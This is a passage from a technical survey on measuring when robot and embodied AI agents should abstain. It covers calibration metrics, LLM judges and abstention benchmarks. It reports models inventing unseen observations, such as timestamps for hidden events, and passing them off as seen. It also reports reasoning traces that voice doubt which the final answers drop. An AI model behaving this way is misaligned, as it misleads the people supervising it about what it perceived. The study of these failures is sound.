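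$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If a failure loses as much as a success gains ($c = 1$), the agent should act whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The threshold rises to 90% for $c = 9$ and 99% for $c = 99$. A robot that may drop a sponge should therefore have a lower threshold than one that may cut a rod too thin, even if they run the same model.

In the ten-task example, the best stopping point also depends on $c$. If $c = 1$, the agent should answer six tasks, for a score of $5 - 1 = 4$. If $c = 9$, it should stop after three, for a score of 3, because answering six would give $5 - 9 = -4$.

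In practice, abstaining usually has a downside, such as a person having to come over and look. If an abstention loses $s$ points, the threshold for answering becomes $(c - s)/(1 + c)$. With $c = 9$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold drops from 90% to 85%.

Many users can't assign a numerical penalty to a failure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses two alternatives that don't require one. The user can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. Conformal methods, covered in a later section, set a threshold from solved examples.

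### Calibration and the Brier score

The cost threshold treats the agent's confidence as its chance of success. An agent is perfectly calibrated if its success rate at every level of confidence equals that confidence. For example, it completes 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) applies this definition to robot trials. A robot's confidence can change during a trial, so the tester has to choose which value to score. Zollo and Zemel mainly use the confidence before the first movement, when there is still time to prevent an accident.

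Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from perfect calibration. The tester sorts $N$ trials into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean confidence}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence on 50 trials and succeeds in 40 of them, and reports 60% on another 50 and succeeds in 30. The first bin is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05.

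Errors within a bin can cancel out. If a bin contains ten tasks at 70% confidence, all of which succeed, and ten at 90%, six of which succeed, its mean confidence and success rate are both 80%. The bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the agent is 30 points off on both groups. Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer trials in each. With ten trials in a bin, a calibrated agent with a true success rate of 60% will show an average gap of about 12 points by chance. This matters for robots because physical trials are slow and testers often have few.

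The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the reported confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. An agent can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The log loss, $-\ln q$ for a success and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a failure, also has this property but punishes confident failures much harder. If an agent fails after reporting 99.99%, its Brier penalty is almost the same as after reporting 99%, while its log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2.

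An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell its successes from its failures. Suppose one agent reports 60% confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 60 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 40 it will fail. A second agent reports 90% on 60 tasks and completes 54, and reports 15% on the other 40 and completes 6. It is also perfectly calibrated and has the same overall success rate, but its confidence shows which tasks it is more likely to fail.

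| | Always 60% | 90% or 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| Risk at 60% coverage | 40% (choosing at random) | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The last row, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every success has higher confidence than every failure.

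The Brier score differs between these two agents, but it also depends on how often an agent succeeds. An agent that always reports 95% confidence and completes 95% of its tasks scores 0.0475, which is better than either agent in the table, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail.

AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it ignores the level of confidence. If the second agent halved all its confidences to 45% and 7.5%, its AUROC would still be 0.875, but with a threshold of 50% it would never act.

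Confidence that is too high or too low overall is easier to correct than confidence that ranks tasks badly. Using tasks the agent has already attempted, a tester can fit a curve that converts reported confidence into the observed success rate. If the curve always rises, the order of the tasks stays the same. Rabanser and Papernot found that such recalibration therefore does little for selective prediction, and *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves that recalibrating a score can improve only its reliability, meaning the match between confidence and success rate. The agent that always reports 60% needs a different source of confidence, because recalibration would still give every task the same score.

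### Checking a language model used as judge

Agents usually reply in free text, so scoring them requires deciding whether each reply is an answer or an abstention. Most of the benchmarks use another language model, the judge, to decide this, and its mistakes affect the abstention rates and PECS.

The judge needs a clear definition of abstention, and published definitions differ. Pramono and colleagues tell their judges to count a hedged reply as an answer if it still commits to one. Kirichenko and colleagues tell theirs to accept some approximate answers as abstentions if they come with a disclaimer. If an agent says that a carton probably weighs about four kilograms but that it can't be sure from a photograph, the first judge should record an answer and the second might record an abstention. Recall figures from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

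The next step is to have several people independently label a sample of responses. Yeke and colleagues had four people label 200 responses as "act" or "abstain". All four agreed on 180, and they settled the rest by discussion, ending with 147 "act" and 53 "abstain". A judge that labeled every response "act" would agree with these labels 73.5% of the time, so raw agreement is not enough to evaluate a judge. GPT-5.4 Mini, which they chose as their judge, agreed on 97.5%. It found 51 of the 53 abstentions and mislabeled 3 of the 147 actions as abstentions.

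Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if the judge gave out its labels at random in the same proportions. For GPT-5.4 Mini, $p_e$ is 0.61 and kappa comes to about 0.94. For the judge that always says "act", kappa is zero. The gap between the two measures can be large in practice: *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a judge with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of only 0.59.

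A judge can also have high overall accuracy but miss most cases of a rare kind. Pramono and colleagues checked a judge that sorted confabulations into types. It was 92% accurate at identifying replies that state the answer can't be determined and then give one anyway, but it found only 5 of the 13 such replies that people had labelled. To get enough of each kind, Kirichenko and colleagues chose their 300 replies from both answerable and unanswerable questions, and included both replies that a first-pass judge had called abstentions and replies it had not. They used half of the replies to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to test it, and it was 88% accurate.

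Their judge also receives the benchmark's label for whether the agent should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. This could bias the judge towards the label and make the agents look better than they are, by raising their measured recall and lowering their measured false abstention. A tester can check for this bias by running the judge on the human-labelled replies with and without the benchmark's label.

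Agreement between human labellers indicates how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to users' challenges, two people agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judge, and kappa was only about 0.4 in both cases. That suggests the boundary between the labels is unclear, and the definition probably needs work before anyone relies on the scores.

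Once the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the method for judging correct answers, and it works in the same way for abstentions. Let $q_1$ be the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises, $q_0$ the share of real answers that it recognises, and $\hat{p}$ the share of replies that it calls abstentions. The corrected rate is

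$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Consider a judge that correctly classifies 90% of abstentions and 90% of answers. If an agent abstains on 40% of unanswerable items, the measured rate will be $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 42\%$, close to the true rate. If it abstains on 2% of answerable items, the measured rate will be 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. The difference between the two rates, which PECS uses, shrinks from 38 points to 30.4. The formula recovers the true rates in both cases.

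The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge correctly scores 90% of one kind of reply and 70% of the other. Narrowing the 95% confidence interval to less than ten points then takes about 200 human labels, however many replies the judge scores. Some of those labels should come from the agent under test, because a new model may hedge in ways that change the judge's error rates.

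## Testing with questions and instructions that call for abstention

To measure abstention recall, a tester needs items on which the agent should abstain. Four benchmarks published between June 2025 and August 2026 contain such items for robots and physical scenes. They remove the answer in different ways, and an agent can do well on some of the benchmarks without looking at the scene.

### Building the items

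The cleanest method is to start with an item that has a known answer and remove one fact. For a lathe planner, the answerable item could ask how far the free end of a steel rod bends under 100 newtons if the rod is 10 mm in diameter and sticks out 100 mm. The answer is 0.34 mm. The unanswerable item leaves out the diameter. If the workshop's rods are between 8 and 12 mm in diameter, the end could bend anywhere from 0.16 to 0.83 mm.

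A question can sometimes still be answered after a fact is removed. If the planner only has to say whether the rod bends by more than 0.1 mm, the answer is yes for every diameter in that range, and the planner should give that answer. To check an item, the tester can calculate or simulate the answer for a range of values of the missing fact and see whether it changes. Adding a third version that omits something irrelevant, such as the rod's colour, also helps. Without it, an agent could do well by abstaining whenever a description looks incomplete.

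TRAPSBench, the benchmark of simulated videos by Pramono and colleagues, has 1,404 matched pairs. In 202 of them, one video shows an event and the other hides it behind a wall. In 500, the outcome depends on a chaotic process, such as dice tumbling down steps or a ball falling through rows of pins, and the second video stops before there is a result. The remaining 702 pairs use the same video twice and change the question. Of the changed questions, 202 are about a detail that isn't visible in the clip, and 500 contain a false premise, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

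Using a simulator doesn't guarantee good items, so someone should look at every pair before trusting a ranking. When people checked each of the original 226 pairs with walls, they found that the pairs shared only 147 distinct answerable clips and that some questions didn't match their videos. Pramono and colleagues corrected 22 pairs, discarded 24 and ran the models again. Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Qwen3-VL Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at the top of the ranking. The correction may not be the only cause, since the companies that host the models may have changed them between runs.

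Wu and colleagues mainly vary the question. They first asked 50 people to watch first-person videos of indoor scenes and write questions for a robot. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% couldn't be answered for lack of evidence or context. This suggests such questions are common, although people may ask stranger questions for a study than when they want something done. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, has 1,636 questions that call for abstention, all written by annotators, and 1,636 answerable ones from an existing set. For example, "What is the object on the wall?" calls for abstention because several objects hang there, whereas "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?" is answerable.

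If a test changes the question but not the scene, the wording alone can reveal whether the question is answerable. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the words of the questions, and it separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with 86% accuracy. Words such as "who" were strong clues. The researchers therefore recommend asking the same question about different scenes. For example, "What shape is the mirror?" is answerable in a room with one mirror but ambiguous in a room with several.

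Half of the pairs in TRAPSBench already keep the question fixed, but an agent could learn a different shortcut, which is to abstain whenever a clip shows a wall or ends abruptly. A tester can guard against this by adding clips where the wall hides nothing relevant and clips that end abruptly but still make the outcome clear.

Yeke and colleagues generate instructions by rule, which is cheaper. They took 1,250 images from five robotics datasets and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list the objects in each, with their size, state and location. A program then searched these lists for conditions that call for abstention, such as an object in a larger size class than a container in the same picture, and inserted them into templates to produce the 6,069 instructions of their benchmark, RoboAbstention. The reason for each label can be traced, but a label can be wrong if the model described the image incorrectly.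 The size rule is also crude, because a larger object such as a coat can fit in a drawer if the robot folds it.

The fourth benchmark, *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tests text-only planners. It gives a model a household task and a list of the objects in the scene, and asks for the goals that a robot should achieve. It creates mismatches in four ways: mentioning an absent object in the task, removing objects that the task needs, replacing object names with synonyms, or swapping the whole scene for an unrelated one. When needed objects are missing, the right response is to produce no plan. The synonym test is less relevant here, because it counts an error when a model writes "washing machine" and the list has "washer". That error can break a robot's software, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about the scene.

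### Results when the prompt doesn't invite abstention

All the results in this section come from prompts that don't mention abstention but aren't quite neutral. The standard prompt in TRAPSBench tells the model that it is part of a robot, stresses accuracy and efficiency, and asks for a final answer. Yeke and colleagues list the robot's abilities and ask the model what it would do to complete the task. The results are relevant to real planners, which often run with similar prompts, but they probably understate how well the same models would do if simply asked whether the task was possible.

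Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models from five families. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best PECS, the score that combines accuracy with the two abstention rates, at 0.292 out of 1. It answered 63% of the answerable items correctly, wrongly abstained on 1.5% of them, and abstained on 49% of the unanswerable ones. More accurate models had lower PECS. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Pro both reached 72% accuracy but abstained on only 30% and 18% of the unanswerable items.

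The total gives equal weight to the two sets with altered videos and the two with altered questions. For a physical agent, it makes more sense to look at the altered-video sets on their own, so the last column of the table averages PECS over those two only.

| Model | Recall: event behind a wall | Recall: chaotic, cut short | Recall: detail nobody could see | Recall: false premise | PECS, all four sets | PECS, altered videos only |
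|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 43% | 41% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 14% | 12% | 45% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36% | 11% | 35% | 58% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 17% | 31% | 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 11% | 12% | 27% | 24% | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 3% | 9% | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Qwen3-VL Instruct ranks second overall, but almost entirely because it detects odd questions. When the question is fine but the video lacks the evidence to answer it, Qwen3-VL Instruct does no better than GPT-5 Pro.

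On AbstainEQA, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.79% of the questions that called for it, while people abstained on 91.17%. GPT-5 abstained on 22% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 1%. Because half of the benchmark's questions are answerable, its precision figures also imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly abstained on only about 4% of the answerable ones.

Yeke and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 26.4%, GPT-5.4 on 12.9% and the open-weight Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a planner that Google built for robots, abstained on only 16.5%. Specialising in robotics evidently didn't make it abstain reliably, although its successor, ER 2, may behave differently.

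None of the four benchmarks includes a model from the second half of 2026. The closest to a current result is GPT-6 Sol's score of 60% on Peng and colleagues' questions that can't be answered from a video. Because the models above differ so much from one another, I would test a newer model rather than extrapolate from their scores.

### Odd wording is easier to notice than missing evidence

Pramono and colleagues found that, averaged over both kinds of scene, the typical model abstained about four times as often when the text of the question made it unanswerable as when the video lacked the evidence to answer it. In one example, Qwen3-VL Instruct correctly replied that a colour has no weight. But when a video of the same kind of scene stopped before the ball had settled, the model explained which way the seesaw would tip and named a bin instead of abstaining.

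The size of this gap depends heavily on which questions stand for "text". It is largest for false premises, some of which are close to nonsense. For the questions about details that nobody could see, it is much smaller, and in the corrected data it disappears for two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 44% of the videos with a wall and 41% of the questions about invisible details, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 36% and 35%. So a better description is that models are good at spotting absurd questions and fairly poor at spotting missing evidence, wherever it is missing. (The figure of four times also comes from the evaluation before the correction, because Pramono and colleagues did not rerun the false-premise questions.)

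Models also abstain more often when the gap is easy to notice. In the original version of the benchmark, they abstained on 41% of items in which two balls enter a tunnel and the question is which comes out first. They never abstained when asked whether a block slides off or whether a ball on a spring clears a barrier. In general, they did better when something obviously blocked the view, as the tunnel does, than when the clip ended too early, since such a clip looks like any other.

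The categories in AbstainEQA show an even wider spread.

| Reason to abstain | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | "What's the area of the bedroom?" | 86% | 52% | 99% |
| Needs physical action | What is inside a closed box? | 61% | 25% | 99% |
| False presupposition | The material of a teddy bear that isn't there | 40% | 13% | 94% |
| Depends on preference | Is the painting beautiful? | 15% | 13% | 75% |
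| Unclear reference | What is on "the white cabinet", if there are several? | 4% | 4% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 74% on the first two rows, which cover the cases most like missing physical evidence, and 10% on the last two. Its total of 42.79% therefore understates how well it notices missing evidence on this benchmark.

But that 74% may overstate how well the model recognizes unanswerable questions, because a question like "Who put the vase on the table?" sounds unanswerable before anyone has looked at the video. On TRAPSBench, where the question sounds ordinary, the same model abstained on only 36% of the videos with a wall and 11% of the chaotic ones. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't prove that the wording is responsible, but it fits the result with the word-based classifier and is a good reason to prefer tests that keep the question fixed.

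### What models do when they fail to abstain

Most failures include an invented observation. Pramono and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify about 100 failures from each of six models, and between 87% and 99% of each model's failures included something that the video didn't show. In one failure, an object's movement was completely hidden, but Gemini 2.5 Pro described the object entering from the right after one second, touching a wall at 3.2 seconds and bouncing back. Two people who labelled a sample of these failures agreed with each other, and with Claude, almost every time.

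A high rate isn't surprising in itself, since any model that describes the hidden outcome has to make something up. But the models mostly reported their answers as things they had seen, when they could have presented them as predictions ("it will probably roll left"). Someone supervising a robot therefore shouldn't take timestamps and other details in an explanation as evidence that the model saw the event.

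With robot instructions, the common failure is to pick a target. Yeke and colleagues used GPT-5.4 Mini to group the 5,289 responses in which GPT-5.4 failed to abstain. The largest groups were:

| What GPT-5.4 did | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Picked one of several possible targets | 964 | Moves the wooden block on the right |
| Treated an uncertain object as confirmed | 702 | Names a specific object and plans how to handle it |
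| Invented an object | 430 | Picks up a red card that doesn't exist |
| Planned to search, then act | 287 | Scans the desk for a missing note and picks it up |
| Planned a physical test without the right sensor | 188 | Squeezes an object to find out whether it is soft |
| Ignored a contradiction | 180 | Follows one of two incompatible requirements |

These groups overlap in meaning, and a language model drew their boundaries, so the exact counts matter less than the order.

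Text-only planners make similar mistakes even with a complete list of what is in the room. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests in VirtualHome, a simulated home, GPT-4o's plans mentioned 3% of the absent objects when the task referred to them only in passing, 31% when the task needed them, and 61% when the whole scene was unrelated to the task. GPT-4o was most likely to invent objects when the task was most clearly impossible. In the unrelated scenes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned 40% of the absent objects and Gemini 2.0 Flash 20%. Neither of these two models mentioned any in a second simulator with simpler tasks. All three models are old by now, and the tests covered only the written goals, not what a robot would have done with them.

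A plan can also be wrong when all its objects and states fit the scene. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and the room had none, one model turned on the shower. Another noted that there was no cat to pick up and set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers instead. Chakraborty and colleagues' main measures count only objects and states that don't fit the scene, so both plans would pass. A tester who checks a plan against the list of available objects also needs to check that it still does what the person asked.

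An unnoticed gap also wastes a mobile robot's time. Wu and colleagues had an agent explore simulated homes to answer questions. When they replaced clear questions with ones that called for abstention but kept the same target objects, the agent reached its target in 61% of runs instead of 77%. It also processed 43% more images, although its paths were only 7% longer on average.

Although the average change was small, 44 of 100 successful runs became longer and 40 became shorter. When the answer wasn't available or needed physical contact, 20 runs became longer and only 5 became shorter. In these cases the agent seems to have kept looking for evidence it couldn't get by looking. When the question was unclear or a matter of taste, the agent more often stopped early.

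### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models aren't reliably better at abstaining. In the GPT-5.4 family, Yeke and colleagues measured abstention rates of 12.9% for the full model, 14.2% for Mini and 12.5% for Nano. On AbstainEQA, recall in the Qwen3-VL family rose from 24% at 2 billion parameters to 34% at 8 billion, then fell to 31% at 32 billion.

More reasoning helps some models and hurts others. On TRAPSBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable items with reasoning and 34% without. In one seesaw video, the version without reasoning described the ball rolling into the blue bin, while the version with reasoning noted that the ball wasn't visible. Qwen3-VL abstained on 29% in its reasoning version and 38% in the version without reasoning. GPT-5 abstained on 12% without reasoning, 10% with high reasoning and 18% in its Pro version. Differences in how the companies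 trained these models may explain the mixed results, but Pramono and colleagues could not test that from outside the companies.

Some reasoning models express doubt about the evidence in their reasoning traces but leave it out of their answers. Pramono and colleagues found this in 17 to 24% of the traces from the failures they examined, with the highest rate in the Qwen3-VL reasoning model. If an agent's developer can read the trace, it may be worth checking for such doubts before the robot moves.

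Reasoning can also make a model more willing to answer, whether or not it should abstain. With reasoning on, the abstention recall of the largest Qwen3-VL model in Wu and colleagues' tests fell from 31% to 22%, and its implied false abstention rate fell from 4.5% to 2%. The difference between the two rates shrank from about 27 points to 20, so the model got worse at distinguishing questions that call for abstention from those that don't, but by less than the fall in recall alone suggests.

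Yeke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 14.2% of instructions with reasoning turned off and 9.8% at the highest reasoning setting, and they suggest that longer reasoning encourages a model to come up with workarounds. The result looks less relevant to physical knowledge when broken down by category. Of the 267 abstentions that the model lost, 260 involved objects missing from the picture or vague instructions such as "move that over there". For instructions that need a sense the robot lacks, abstention rose from 26% to 41% at the low setting, then fell to 25% at the highest. For physically impossible instructions, it rose from none out of 50 to four.

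HEAL tested one of its older planners, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with and without reasoning. In the unrelated scenes, the model mentioned 62% of the absent objects with reasoning and 47% without. On TRAPSBench, reasoning made the same model more cautious. The effect of reasoning therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

The output format can also affect results. Pramono and colleagues repeated their tests with an instruction to reply in JSON, a structured format that many agents use to pass plans to other software. The instruction didn't mention abstention. On chaotic videos, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall rose from 43% to 67%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 17% to 8%. Across all 16 models, PECS rose for ten and fell for six, usually by very little.

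### How much of this concerns physical knowledge

Only 50 of the 6,069 instructions in RoboAbstention, less than 1%, are physically impossible to carry out. They all come from one rule about objects that are too big for a container, so none involves weight, friction, heat or strength. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 13 of the 50 and GPT-5.4 refused one. With so few items, the true refusal rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash could plausibly be from 16% to 40%.

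Another 1,067 instructions need a sense the robot doesn't have, such as smell. These also test physical knowledge, since they concern the robot's own body. Together, the 1,117 instructions make up 18% of the benchmark, and the ranking on them differs. Gemini 2.5 Flash still leads with 44%, but Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 moves ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 19% to 17%, and Llama 4 Maverick drops from third place to last.

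More than half of the instructions depend on what the speaker refers to or wants, and for these a sensible guess may be better than a question. The rule for ambiguous objects selects several objects of the same kind with the same visible attributes, and a template then produces an instruction such as "pick up the red bowl". If the two bowls are alike, most people would be happy with either. GPT-5.4 never abstained on the 420 instructions of this kind, which is scored as complete failure but might be quite acceptable in a kitchen. It would be less acceptable if one of the bowls were metal and about to go into a microwave. A fair test would have to specify what happens if the robot picks the wrong object.

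I think the benchmark also penalises some good behaviour. Its prompt tells the robot that it can move around, and each picture shows only part of a room. If someone asks for a note that isn't in view, a helpful person would look around and pick it up if they found it. The judge can count this plan as a failure because it ends in action. The judge is also told to count "I would first check the temperature, and if cool, I would pick it up" as acting. That is right if the robot has no thermometer, but a robot with one should check before acting. Similarly, a robot may be able to judge softness with only a camera, by squeezing an object in its gripper and watching it deform.

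The lack of answerable instructions is a bigger problem. Without them, the main results of Yeke and colleagues can't show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash got 39% because it is better at recognising bad instructions or because it just refuses more often. A tester who uses these items should add ordinary instructions for the same pictures.

TRAPSBench avoids most of these problems, and its items are about physical events. But the unanswerable half of its items covers only what no observer could know, so a model that abstains on them may still fail to notice that it doesn't know how far a rod bends.

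The answerable half gives a little evidence about this. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of those items correctly and abstained on 1.5%, so it answered roughly a quarter incorrectly. Even if it would have got all the items it abstained on wrong, it abstained on only about one in twenty of the items it couldn't answer correctly. So the low false abstention rate that PECS rewards also means that the model rarely detected its own failures.

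The dice show this most clearly. In the original evaluation, models named the right colour for the top face in 25.5% of the answerable videos, where guessing among six colours gives 17%. They abstained on 1.8% and gave a wrong colour in more than 70%. The answerable chaotic videos show the result, so a model has to read a small coloured face but doesn't have to predict anything. They therefore test whether a model notices that it can't see well enough, rather than whether it notices that it lacks a physical fact.

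The lathe items from the start of this section come closer to testing for missing physical knowledge. The version without a diameter tests whether the planner detects missing information, while the complete version, with rods whose bending the planner usually gets wrong, tests whether it detects that it lacks the physical knowledge to answer.

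## Getting a confidence estimate from the agent

To abstain at the right times, an agent needs an estimate of how likely it is to succeed at a task. Developers can get this estimate from the text the agent writes, from the probabilities the model assigns to its words or movements, or from the model's internal activations. A company that rents a model through an online service often has access only to the text.

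| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | A few words, or a second call |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text | Several full runs, often five to twenty |
| Probability of an answer option | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Probability of action tokens | Token probabilities of a VLA | Almost none, or a batch of about 20 predictions |
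| Classifier on hidden states | The model's internal activity | Almost none, after training on labelled examples |

Whichever signal a developer picks, its raw values usually need recalibration on solved tasks before they can serve as probabilities of success.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask. A planner might reply that it is 80% sure the shelf will hold the carton.

*Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents playing Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. The 30 tasks ranged from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond, with at most 6,000 steps per attempt. The agents ran on GPT-4V or on one of two models fine-tuned for the game, MineLLM and STEVE. Each agent stated how well it had perceived the scene and, just before acting, how likely its plan was to work. The researchers averaged these figures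 over the steps of a task and over five attempts.

They compared five ways of asking for a confidence estimate. In each cell below, the first number is the expected calibration error (lower is better) and the second is the AUROC (higher is better, and 0.5 is chance).

| Way of asking | GPT-4V | MineLLM | STEVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.27 / 0.69 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.58 |
| In a new session, where the agent reviews its answer | 0.21 / 0.76 | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.32 / 0.69 |
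| After step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 / 0.83 | 0.34 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.72 |
| After writing a plan | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
| For several candidate answers, each with a probability | 0.17 / 0.73 | 0.43 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.68 |

Reasoning before stating a confidence helped all three models. MineLLM's confidence estimates still did a poor job of separating its successes from its failures, and Yu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had damaged its ability to express uncertainty in words. That possibility is a concern for robotics, where developers often fine-tune planners for one machine.

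The researchers also had the agents take three steps before stating a confidence: sample several possible actions, reinterpret the scene, and consider hypotheticals, such as what they would do if the object in front were not an obstacle. With the direct question, GPT-4V scored 0.17 and 0.83 when it used all three steps. Step-by-step reasoning alone had produced about the same results, so the extra steps may not be worthwhile.

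When Yu and colleagues separated confidence in perception from confidence in the plan, confidence in perception predicted success better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.71. An agent may therefore be better at judging whether it has seen a pig than whether its plan for catching one will work.

Small differences in this study are probably noise. In one analysis, the researchers varied how many times the agent repeated each extra step, starting from zero. At zero repetitions the three conditions should be identical, but their calibration errors were 0.18, 0.25 and 0.23. GPT-4V is also an old model now, and Minecraft has its own physics. For example, most blocks stay in the air when a player removes the block below, so the study doesn't test confidence about weight, friction or stiffness.

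A model's stated confidence can be right on average and still have little to do with its reasoning about the task at hand. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using maths problems with pictures and a small open-weight vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B. When they replaced only the model's written description of the picture, its stated confidence barely changed in about 40% of cases. For a version of the model that other researchers had retrained to be better calibrated, the figure was 82 to 90%. Hiding the model's entire reasoning from it raised its confidence instead of lowering it.

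Even after the original model expressed doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", its confidence changed by no more than 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 78.5% of cases. A planner could therefore write that the bowl might be metal and still report 90% confidence in putting it in the microwave. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced the retrained model, describes a related failure in its error analysis, where some confident wrong answers came from expectations that overrode the evidence in the image.

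These models are small, and larger ones may do better. But when four recent Claude models made confident predictions on Ferrara's domino puzzles, they were right only about 60% of the time, which suggests that larger models have this problem too.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also run the agent several times on the same task and count how many answers match. If eight of ten plans use a two-handed grip, the confidence in that grip is 80%. To count matches, the developer needs a tolerance for numerical answers and a second model to decide which free-text answers mean the same thing.

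Ten runs take about ten times as much compute as one and still give a coarse estimate. An agent that chooses the same grip 75% of the time will choose it in all ten runs in about one of every eighteen tests ($0.75^{10} \approx 0.056$). The repeated runs also have to stop once the agent has produced a plan, before it acts. As Zollo and Zemel point out, a robot may be unable to make several complete attempts in the physical world, for example because it breaks a vase on the first one.

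Agreement between repeated answers can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, such as always guessing a typical weight for a sealed carton. It can also fail when the model correctly abstains, because ten identical abstentions match as closely as ten identical answers. This may partly explain why a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning did little better than chance in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its average AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions was about 0.53 across ten text models.

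### The probability of an answer option

With access to token probabilities, a developer can turn the decision into a multiple-choice question. The planner lists possible actions, labels them A to D, and then has to name one letter. Before choosing, the model computes a score $z_k$ for each letter, and the probability of option $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax converts scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. Getting these probabilities takes only one extra token. KnowNo, a system described in the next section, uses such probabilities to decide when a robot should ask for help.

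The probabilities add up to 100% even if every option is bad. If the planner lists four ways to grip a carton and all four are too weak, one of them may still get 83%. Adding an option such as "none of these" or "I can't tell" helps only if the model gives that option a high probability when it applies.

Reasoning also changes what an answer's probability means, because once a model has written a page of argument for option B, the next token is almost certain to be B, whether or not the argument is sound. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured this effect in VLMs. For InternVL3-9B on a set of visual maths problems, reasoning raised the calibration error of the answer's probability from 0.047 to 0.200. But reasoning improved the calibration of agreement among repeated answers in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Of the three measures compared, the answer's probability was the best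 calibrated in 13 of the 16 combinations without reasoning, while agreement was the best in 13 with reasoning. Most current planners reason before they answer, so the answer's probability may be the wrong measure for them, even though it takes little compute.

### The probability of action tokens

A VLA may have no way to state its confidence, but many VLAs choose movements in the same way that a language model chooses words. At each moment, the model picks one token for each dimension of the movement, such as moving forward, rotating the wrist or closing the gripper. Zollo and Zemel take the probability of each chosen token and average them:

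$$c = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_D}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions and $q_d$ the probability of the token chosen for dimension $d$. The average can hide a problem in one dimension. If six dimensions have a probability of 95% and the gripper has 30%, the result is still 86%.

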